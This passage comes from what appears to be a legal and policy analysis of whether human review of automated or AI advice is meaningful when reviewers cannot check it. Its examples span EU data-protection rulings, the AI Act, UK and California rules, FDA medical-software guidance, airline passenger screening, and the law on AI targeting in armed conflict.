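The court therefore looked for evidence of a process and did not ask whether the reviewers could tell fraud from innocent behaviour. An interview is fairly good evidence of a process, because it gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. But the fourth driver lost his account too, and an interviewer who always sided with the software could have held the same conversation. To satisfy this test, a company could call every driver and keep notes. That would be an improvement, though perhaps a small one for drivers whose alleged fraud nobody can verify.

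The ruling also shows why it helps to keep records. The Working Party tells organisations to record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of their data processing. Written policies are weaker evidence than such records. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber responded to its 2026 fine by saying that its policies include human reviews, although the Dutch authority had found the deactivations at issue to be fully automated.

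Human involvement also affected what the drivers could find out. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on all three cases, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, including about fraud scores. The companies had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the general weight of each. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the driver who had an interview did not benefit from it. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. In 2020, the Austrian data-protection authority had granted a request for information about a decision that was not solely automated.

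### What an explanation lets people check

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile-phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the explanation of the assessment must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

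Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been €400 a month higher. She can check whether the bank used the right income. If it used last year's salary, she has found an error that an officer might never have noticed, and she can ask for a review. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch data protection authority thinks an explanation should let people check whether the data are accurate and the processing is lawful.

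She can't check whether €400 *should* have made the difference. The statement would be equally true of a model that predicts defaults well and of one that gives income far too much weight. In Goldman's terms, the explanation makes the input exoteric but leaves the model's soundness esoteric. Testing the model's soundness would take repayment data on many borrowers, which no individual applicant has. An explanation simple enough for a layperson may also leave out the interactions between factors that caused a mistake.

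Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap that Metikoš describes. It gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right still applies when an officer is involved. Because the article relies on the high-risk classification, the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 probably delays it too.

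Article 86 requires the deployer to explain only the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might write that the system gave the applicant 38 points out of 100, that the bank normally refuses anyone below 45, and that an officer found no reason to make an exception. This explanation may well satisfy Article 86, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether 38 was the right score.

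The officer may know no more than the applicant, because these rights belong to the person affected by the decision. But the Working Party says that a lender relying on a credit agency's score must be able to explain it to the applicant. A bank that complied would have to get the explanation from the agency and could then show it to its officers too.

### The UK and California

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act does not mention the reviewer's ability to evaluate the output.

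The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, addresses that ability more directly in its guidance on AI and data protection, written before the Act. It expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation and consider other factors. It also warns that reviewers who cannot interpret a system's output may start agreeing with it without judgement, which makes the resulting decisions effectively solely automated. This is close to a rule that reviewing uncheckable advice does not count. But the guidance is not binding, and it concerns reviewers who stop trying. It is less clear how the regulator would treat a reviewer who keeps trying to assess the advice but cannot.

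California's rules on automated decision-making technology are more precise. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, must comply from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

- she knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
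- she has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The requirement to analyse the output goes further than the UK Act's wording and would exclude a manager who simply clicks through a list of rejected candidates. But interpreting a score only requires knowing what it means. A recruiter would probably meet all three conditions if she analysed a score of 62 by comparing it with the candidate's CV and found nothing that contradicted it, even if she had no idea whether the candidate would have done the job well.

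When a reviewer meets these requirements, the technology falls outside the definition, and the business does not have to notify people, let them opt out or explain how it uses the technology. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. The regulator removed that provision before adopting the rules, which left much ordinary advice outside the definition.

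### A diligent officer who still cannot tell

Suppose the bank gives its officer an hour instead of ten minutes. She has full authority to grant the loan, knows what the score means, reads the whole file and calls the applicant. She still cannot tell whether a score of 38 is right, so she follows the system and refuses the loan.

| Rule | Does her review count? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably. She has authority and lending experience, and she considered the relevant data |
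| UK Act | Probably under the Act's wording. The regulator's guidance leaves more room for doubt |
| California's rules | Probably, because she can interpret the score and has analysed it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Uncertain. Her effort alone does not show that anyone can oversee the system effectively |

The California result is partly hypothetical because the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that banks collect for consumer loans under federal law.

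Article 22 may also apply despite a bank officer's careful review if the score came from a credit agency. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. An officer who can find no grounds to disagree with the score will draw on it strongly, however long she spends on the file.

Judging reviewers by their effort is practical, because a bank can control and document how long its officers spend on a file and what they read. It also spares a conscientious officer from being treated like one who never opened the file. But a wrongly refused applicant gets the same result either way, and the officer's diligence may even leave her worse off, because a review that counts can take away her right to a second one.

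### Review under Article 22 and oversight under Article 14

Baum and Laux argue that good oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the kind of human involvement that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. On their reading, Article 22 seems to require a human in the loop, meaning someone present in the chain of decision, and Article 14 a human on the loop, meaning an effective overseer.

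This describes the two texts fairly, but the gap between them is smaller in practice. The Working Party and the Amsterdam court both refused to accept a person's mere presence as enough. The remaining difference is that the Amsterdam court looked at what a reviewer did in each driver's case, while Article 14 is about whether people can effectively oversee the system as a whole.

Inadequate review also has different consequences under the two laws. If an officer's review is only a token gesture, the refusal becomes a solely automated decision, which is either unlawful or subject to the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR. If oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is ineffective, the provider or deployer may have breached that Act, but this does not by itself make the refusal an automated decision or give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider it.

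Many banks will probably want the same officer to satisfy both rules. Baum and Laux warn that this creates a conflict, because an officer who must approve each case before it can proceed is part of the process she is supposed to oversee. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the officer's judgement differs from independent benchmarks.

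A higher-level overseer cannot replace the officer, though. A risk team that suspends a failing model may provide much of the oversight that Article 14 requires, but it does not decide individual loan applications, so its work does not take any refusal outside Article 22. The officer who reads each file can take a refusal outside Article 22, even if she never catches one of the model's mistakes.

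## Laws that ask whether the basis of advice can be examined

The AI Act's oversight article and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions mainly concern what an overseer is able to do or what a reviewer did. A few laws include a condition that somebody be able to examine the basis of the advice. One such condition keeps self-learning systems out of part of the EU's screening of airline passengers. Another helps decide whether software that advises doctors counts as a medical device under US law. These conditions address the problem of uncheckable advice more directly than a requirement for human involvement does. But a doctor or an official may be able to read the basis for a recommendation and still not know whether the recommendation is right.

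### Screening airline passengers

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit screens travellers for possible involvement in terrorism or serious crime by comparing their data with police databases or by applying "pre-determined criteria", such as features of a booking or journey. A match works as advice, which an official has to review before the unit passes it on to the police or another authority.

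In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in June 2022 but interpreted it narrowly. In paragraph 194, the Court held that the word "pre-determined" "precludes the use of artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems" if they are "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights.

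Paragraph 195 gives a further reason, which does not depend on that word. The argument is roughly this:

1. AI technology is opaque, so officials might be unable to find out why a program "arrived at a positive match".
2. Using it would therefore be "liable to render redundant the individual review of positive matches" that the directive requires.
3. It may also deprive passengers of their "right to an effective judicial remedy", in particular the chance to challenge a result as discriminatory.

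By "redundant", the Court evidently meant that the review would achieve nothing if the official could not find out why the program had flagged the passenger, even though the official could still open every file and sign every form. The Court also made the passenger's remedy depend on being able to find out that reason, whereas the laws on human oversight mostly treat the remedy and the official's review as separate matters.

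The judgment then requires objective criteria that let officials verify whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's result to the program's. A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where state security is under threat.

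These reviews matter because the screening is often wrong. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, five out of six people the automated analysis flagged were false matches. Suppose a unit has 600 matches, 100 of them correct. An official who forwards a third of them at random sends on about 33 correct matches and 167 false ones, so the proportion of false matches does not change. If she can tell them apart well enough to forward 90% of the correct matches and only 20% of the false ones, she sends on 90 correct and 100 false. A capable reviewer helps far more here than in the bank example, where 95% of the recommendations were right.

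The Court also ruled that a unit may not forward a match if, after the review, it has nothing that could justify a reasonable suspicion. The bank officer who could find no fault with a score of 38 did the opposite and followed it. The Court's rule protects innocent passengers even when nobody can judge the advice, but the unit will also drop some correct matches.

### How far the passenger-data ruling goes

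It is not clear which systems the Court meant to exclude. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the exact scope of the prohibition is debatable, but the Court clearly insists on human intervention. Many machine-learning systems stop learning before release, when their developers fix the weights. Such a system can't modify its own criteria, so it arguably escapes paragraph 194. But it may be as opaque as one that keeps learning, and the concern in paragraph 195 would still apply. Conversely, paragraph 194 would exclude a simple points system that adjusted its own weights every night, even if an official could see every weight.

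The Advocate General's opinion, on which the Court relied, gives some support to the view that opacity is a problem in itself. An Advocate General is a legal adviser to the Court who proposes a solution before the judges rule. *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, a commentary on the opinion, interprets it as excluding at least some machine-learning systems because they lack transparency.

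It is also unclear whether a unit may use machine learning to find promising criteria, which officials then check and fix in advance. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the judgment as aiming to limit the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. The words "without human intervention or review" seem to allow this use if the human review is genuine. But officials could approve a criterion because it worked on old data, without understanding why, and they would then have much the same trouble reviewing individual matches.

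The ruling interprets one directive, so it does not ban opaque systems elsewhere. Paragraph 194 is hard to apply to a law that does not mention pre-determined criteria. Paragraph 195 might apply more widely, because the right to an effective remedy comes from Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and is not limited to airline passengers. However, the Court wrote only that opacity "might" prevent understanding and "may" deprive people of a remedy, so a government could still argue that its own system does neither.

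### Software that advises doctors

American law also makes it matter whether someone can examine a recommendation, but it does not ban software that fails the test. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment;
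- its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
- its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the intention is not for the professional to rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

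The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these conditions in non-binding guidance. It issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected one on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the January revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

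For the fourth condition, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that the vendor identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, and summarise the results of clinical studies. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. The vendor may use another approach if a professional can still review the basis for the software's advice.

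Two of FDA's examples, one for cancer and one for depression, are almost the same product. Each uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to rank approved treatments by analysing outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. FDA considers the cancer software exempt but the depression software a device.

| What the doctor gets | Chemotherapy ranking (exempt) | Depression ranking (device) |
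|---|---|---|
| The patient information the software used | Yes | Yes |
| Enough time to assess the studies | Expected | Expected |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| The studies that best match the patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drugs' labelling | Yes | No |

In a third example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Regardless of its accuracy, it is a device because the doctor cannot see exactly which information it used, whether the vendor validated it on independent data, or which variables led to the recommendation.

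FDA also does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act urgently. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates someone's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. This fits the idea that whether advice can be checked depends on who is overseeing it and how much time they have. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so a vendor whose software predicts events over the next week has to guess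 whether it qualifies.

Software also cannot qualify if it makes recommendations to patients, even if it explains them well. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that doctors can use a list of clinical studies to check a recommendation and that most patients can't.

### A ban and a lost exemption

An opaque system that screens passengers against pre-set criteria may not be used. Vendors can still sell opaque software for doctors if they meet the requirements for medical devices. These can include getting FDA clearance or approval before sale, which usually requires showing in some form that the software is safe and effective.

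When nobody can check a program's advice, American device regulation lets the vendor provide evidence of how the program performs instead of an explanation. This has a clear advantage over a ban, which would deprive patients of even a program that diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, merely because nobody can follow its reasoning. Doctors can't use the evidence to identify which diagnoses are wrong, but it can show whether the program does more good than harm.

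A ban makes more sense where evidence of a system's accuracy is scarce or where the person affected has a right to contest the individual result. Such evidence is scarce in passenger screening because few passengers are terrorists and a passenger unit may never learn what happened to someone it let through. A low error rate can justify using a system in general, but it does not give a wrongly flagged passenger anything to dispute in court.

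An American court applied similar reasoning to teachers in Houston. The school district based a significant part of their evaluations on scores that an outside company calculated with a secret algorithm, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas called this a new question in its circuit and let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go ahead. According to the opinion, as quoted by the teachers' union AFT, the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

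The district replied that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to replicate their scores to the last decimal point. But an error of one hundredth of a point could turn a positive rating into a negative one. Ravitch's *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (2017) quotes the judge's conclusion that when a public agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". The parties then settled, and Education Week (2017) reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on unverifiable scores. The ruling came from a single trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

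All these conditions are easier to enforce than a rule that overseers must be effective, because nobody has to know which recommendations were wrong. To show that the depression software fails FDA's test, an inspector only has to look at what it gives the doctor, and could do so before any patient takes the recommended drug.

### Readable reasons and sufficient reasons

An inspector who reads an explanation can confirm that it exists and that a doctor would understand it. It is harder to confirm that the explanation is sufficient, meaning that it lets the doctor judge whether the recommendation is right. An explanation can do this only if it tends to look worse when the recommendation is wrong.

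Suppose the depression software adds everything that FDA found missing. It ranks treatments for 100 patients and puts the wrong treatment first for ten of them. In every case it cites real studies, links to the full reports and shows how closely the participants resembled the patient. If these explanations are just as convincing for the ten patients as for the other ninety, the doctor cannot tell from reading them which patients got the wrong recommendation.

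The software would probably still qualify for the exemption, but FDA does ask for much more than a plausible sentence next to each recommendation. A doctor who has a patient's kidney results, and learns that the software did not have them, may have a good reason to reject its first choice. For software that applies published guidelines, a readable explanation may also be enough, because the doctor can compare the patient with the guideline's criteria. Checking a recommendation is harder when it comes from a statistical model that weighs many factors at once. FDA does not exclude these models, and it lists AI techniques among the approaches that a vendor might summarise for the user.

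The guidance also does not generally require a vendor to show that doctors who read the explanations reject bad recommendations more often than good ones. Trials with clinicians could measure this directly, but the exemption does not depend on their results. The guidance mentions only that some developers may need to do usability testing.

The exemption makes sense if the doctor's review replaces part of FDA's review. But if the doctor can read the software's reasons and they aren't enough to check its advice, the software may escape FDA's review without getting a useful one from the doctor. A competitor that admits its product is opaque could have to prove more, so vendors have a reason to add explanations even when the explanations don't help anyone catch mistakes.

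The passenger-data ruling handles this problem somewhat better. A program might flag a passenger because she booked late, paid in cash and took an indirect route. An official can read these reasons and confirm all three facts in a minute, so the program is not opaque in the sense of paragraph 195. The official may still have no idea whether people who travel like this are likely to be criminals. But the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the official to look for a reasonable suspicion, and confirming that the passenger paid in cash doesn't obviously provide one. This requirement is weakened because the unit is supposed to choose criteria that target people whom it might reasonably suspect. An official could therefore argue that the pattern is itself the ground for suspicion, in which case the official's review would add very little.

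In Houston, the court was mainly concerned with whether teachers could check the calculation. A teacher with access to the data and the code might find that someone had entered a pupil's mark incorrectly, and due process gave her a way to contest such errors. It gave her little way to contest the formula itself, even if she believed it was a bad measure of teaching. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the court rejected the claim that the scores were irrational and accepted that the district could use a blunt statistical tool.

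### Expert challenge in banks

US bank regulators come closer to asking whether advice is right. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need enough expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings.

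The experts also compare the model's outputs with what happened. A lending model with excellent explanations would still do badly if the borrowers it favoured kept defaulting. The guidance applies the same principles to models from outside vendors, even if their code is secret, since a bank can monitor results without seeing the code. The experts assess the model over many loans, so the loan officer doesn't have to judge each recommendation herself for these checks to work.

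But unlike the other rules, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also left out generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so the guidance does not cover an assistant that reads an applicant's file and writes the officer a persuasive case for refusal. Banks are to work out suitable controls for such tools through their own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the regulators, said in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these tools.

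## Human control of weapons and AI targeting advice

Armed forces that use AI to suggest targets can rarely test it against a large record of past cases, as a bank can test its lending model against thousands of past loans. The AI Act does not apply to these forces. The international debate about AI in war has centred on meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep a substantive role in decisions to use force. No treaty on autonomous weapons requires this yet, and states' draft texts would not cover most software that only nominates targets for a person to approve. The law of armed conflict already requires commanders who receive such advice to do everything feasible to verify a target.

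### Where the idea came from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had said that weapons would always remain under human control. The group replied that this assurance meant little until the government explained what kind of control it had in mind, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

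Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 paper for the group. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. But someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control either. That person is in nearly the same position as a commander who approves strikes on advice he cannot check. The idea therefore covered this problem from early on, although the negotiations that followed have mostly been about weapons that can fire without anyone pressing a button.

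### What makes control meaningful

Roff and Moyes looked for four things: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the technology and the context; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing in 2015 for an American think tank, put more weight on what the operator knows. They wrote that operators must make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and have effective control of the weapon through testing and training.

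The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract definition in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Their definition has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
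- *Tracing*: its outcomes can be traced to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a system recommends strikes on buildings where many militants' phones are active. One night the phones are active in a hospital because the militants are wounded. If the system would still recommend the strike, it fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond to the commander's strong reason not to attack a hospital. A commander who approves whatever the system recommends does not fix this, since he and the system together still do not respond to that reason. Tracing can also fail if the engineer who understands the software knows nothing about the strike and the commander who understands the strike does not understand the software.

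Neither condition requires anyone to be able to judge each output when it is given. A system that reliably responded to the right reasons could satisfy both, even if the commander could not tell which of its recommendations were wrong. The three definitions therefore treat advice that humans cannot check differently from one another.

| Definition | Could uncheckable targeting advice satisfy it? |
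|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably not, because the commander has no basis for a timely judgement |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Only if a good track record counts as enough information |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, if the system tracks the right reasons and somebody responsible understands it |

Under the last definition, someone still has to show that the system responds to the right reasons. Without many past strikes whose results are known, that may be as hard as checking the advice.

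### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, its task and the circumstances, and that it need not mean manual control of every shot. A ship's defences may have to shoot down several missiles in a few seconds, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot.

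This flexibility makes the standard hard to breach, since almost any arrangement is appropriate in some circumstances. But for AI advice, "judgment" may be a more demanding requirement than "control". In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a commentary on international law, Villar argues that the debate has focused too much on control and too little on whether people actually assess the lawfulness of an attack. A commander with a working veto controls the launch, but if he has no basis for using the veto, it's hard to say that he has exercised much judgment about the target.

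The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including some that find and rank potential targets for an operator to choose from, so it comes closer to covering advice than its reputation suggests. But it applies to American weapon systems, and an intelligence program that produces a list of buildings is not obviously a weapon system.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW operates by consensus, which gives each party something close to a veto. A Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the work since 2017.

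The group's drafts became less strict about human control. A version from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from that December, no longer had this separate prohibition. It described such judgement and control as "needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and listed measures that states should take:

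- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- stop the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time.

The draft also asked states to prevent automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide understandable interfaces. These provisions could help with targeting advice, but they applied only to lethal autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had also moved the requirement for human judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. That move makes it harder to argue that the requirement restates a rule that already applies to every use of force.

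On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report by consensus. At a preparatory meeting that month, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains a requirement of control and human judgement, but states disagree on what it adds. Just before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript of that session. At the preparatory meeting, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, while Austria regretted that important paragraphs had disappeared at the last minute.

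The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that military powers including the US and Russia opposed one, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating it. The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

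Meaningful human control is therefore a widely supported principle, but what it requires is not settled. Existing law does imply some human role. The December draft affirmed that international humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander can't excuse an unlawful strike by saying the software was responsible for the decision.

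### Weapons that attack and software that nominates

The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes most AI targeting advice. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If software can only propose a target and an officer must approve the strike, a human being has intervened, even if the officer took only five seconds or could not judge the proposal.

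In Geneva, the need for human approval separates the two kinds of system, whereas under the European Commission's approach to the AI Act, adding a human approver does not change a system's classification.

An earlier draft, from 2024, partly closed this gap by also covering weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported the clause as a guard against loopholes and argued that states must not permit any practice in the use of force that lacks meaningful human control. The clause would have made the quality of the human's involvement relevant, though only for weapon systems. The December 2025 text omits it.

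Because the definition uses the word "capable", it still covers a network that can find a target and fire on its own, even if its owners choose to have someone approve each shot. EJIL: Talk! argues that the definition might also cover parts of a network that could contribute to an attack. An analysis program might then need a legal review as part of a weapon, although it is unclear whether states intended this. A program that only gives analysts a list and is not connected to any weapon would presumably fall outside the definition.

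Under the chair's explanation of the definition, a weapon that engages a "specific group of targets" appears to fall outside it if the personnel responsible for the attack "have themselves determined" the group, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. But an AI system may have proposed the formation, and the personnel may have approved it without being able to check the proposal. The explanation left open whether such approval counts as determining the targets. If it does, AI advice that humans cannot check could help take a weapon out of the rules on autonomous weapons.

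*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate in the third phase. Decision-support systems can describe a situation, predict events or recommend actions across several phases.

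This makes the influence of advice harder to see. A program might add a building to a target list in March, and an officer might approve the strike in May without knowing that a program had proposed the target. If the building was listed by mistake, the officer would have overseen the attack but not the step where the mistake happened.

Blanchard and Bruun also find that autonomous weapons and advisory systems cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a military vehicle can attack it immediately, while an advisory system causes harm only if somebody acts on the mistake. This gives people a chance to prevent the harm, but automation bias can lead them to approve the advice passively. The difference in risk therefore depends on how well people can recognise bad advice, and if they cannot recognise it at all, their approval mainly adds delay.

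Blanchard and Bruun consider three options for advisory systems: including them in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or taking no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between advisory systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, and recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. There is a case for separating the two, because the Geneva talks took more than ten years to reach a non-binding text on a narrower subject, and armed forces use decision support for so many purposes that a definition would be even harder to agree on.

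### A limit on the "primary basis" of a decision

The campaign group Article 36 has proposed a rule that applies directly to AI targeting advice. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They argue that those rules should prevent AI systems from being "the primary basis for life and death decisions".

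The wording resembles the American exemption for medical software and the European Court's "draws strongly" test for credit scores. Like them, it would not require an investigator to know whether the advice was right.

Under such a rule, a commander could treat an AI recommendation as a lead, but it would not be enough if he could neither check nor corroborate it. If a system flagged a warehouse, he would have to find other grounds for believing that it held weapons, such as a reliable informant or images of rockets going in.

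Corroboration may be less independent than it looks. If the informant's report was one of the inputs that led the system to flag the warehouse, the commander would be counting the same evidence twice. He might also look for confirmation only after seeing the recommendation, and mistake an ordinary lorry for a weapons delivery. To be effective, a rule would need to require evidence that the system had not used, preferably assessed by an analyst who had not seen its conclusion.

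The main objection is that the rule could lead to more deaths if the AI is more accurate than the evidence that replaces it. Guyot and Moyes reply that the benefits of AI accuracy are hypothetical, while so far there have been more attacks with "scant human evaluation". Their reply is a good reason to distrust general promises about precision, but a weaker reason to reject a particular system that has reduced civilian deaths in realistic tests, if one exists.

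### The duty to verify a target

Existing law does not address the primary basis of a decision. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The US, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross's study of customary law treats the duty to verify as binding on all states.

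This duty covers advice because it applies to the people who plan or decide, whatever tools they use. They have the same duty whether they rely on an informant's tip, a radar image or an AI recommendation.

"Feasible" means practicable, taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander whose troops are under fire may have to act on one blurred image, but if the target is an empty-looking depot that will still be there tomorrow, the commander can usually send a drone to look again. An army that aims for a hundred strikes a day cannot easily claim that spending an hour on each was not feasible, because the shortage of time is partly its own choice.

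Courts and military lawyers judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. Someone who took proper care but was wrong has not necessarily broken the law. The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one, but it does not say what probability of error counts as doubt. A commander whose system reports 90% confidence therefore has no legal threshold to compare that number with.

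### Can uncheckable advice satisfy the duty?

On a strict reading, it cannot:

1. The commander must do everything feasible to verify the target.
2. To verify a claim is to test it in a way that could show it to be false.
3. A commander who is as likely to approve a wrong recommendation as a right one has not tested it.
4. So his approval does not verify anything.

Villar reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Programs that only display information leave people to assess a target themselves, but other programs turn the data into targets ready for attack. The officer who approves such a target lacks the awareness of context that the law requires. For example, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so an officer needs to know what a person is doing now. A match with a pattern of past behaviour may not show this.

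Villar attributes part of the problem to AI's inability to infer context. This seems too general, since current models can read a conversation or describe events in a video. But describing the context better does not solve the commander's problem if he cannot tell an accurate description from a plausible mistake.

The strict reading is hard to reconcile with ordinary military practice. Commanders have always relied on information they could not check themselves, such as a code-breaker's translation or a specialist's reading of a radar trace, and nobody thinks they must learn cryptography before they can attack. The law lets them rely on an organisation that collects and tests information, provided the reliance is reasonable.

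This supports a more permissive reading, on which a system with a better record than human analysts can be part of verification. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal gave this reading some support when it said that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they have worked adequately in a very high percentage of cases. The committee also expected commanders to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. If a program reliably spotted civilians whom analysts missed, not using it might breach the duty.

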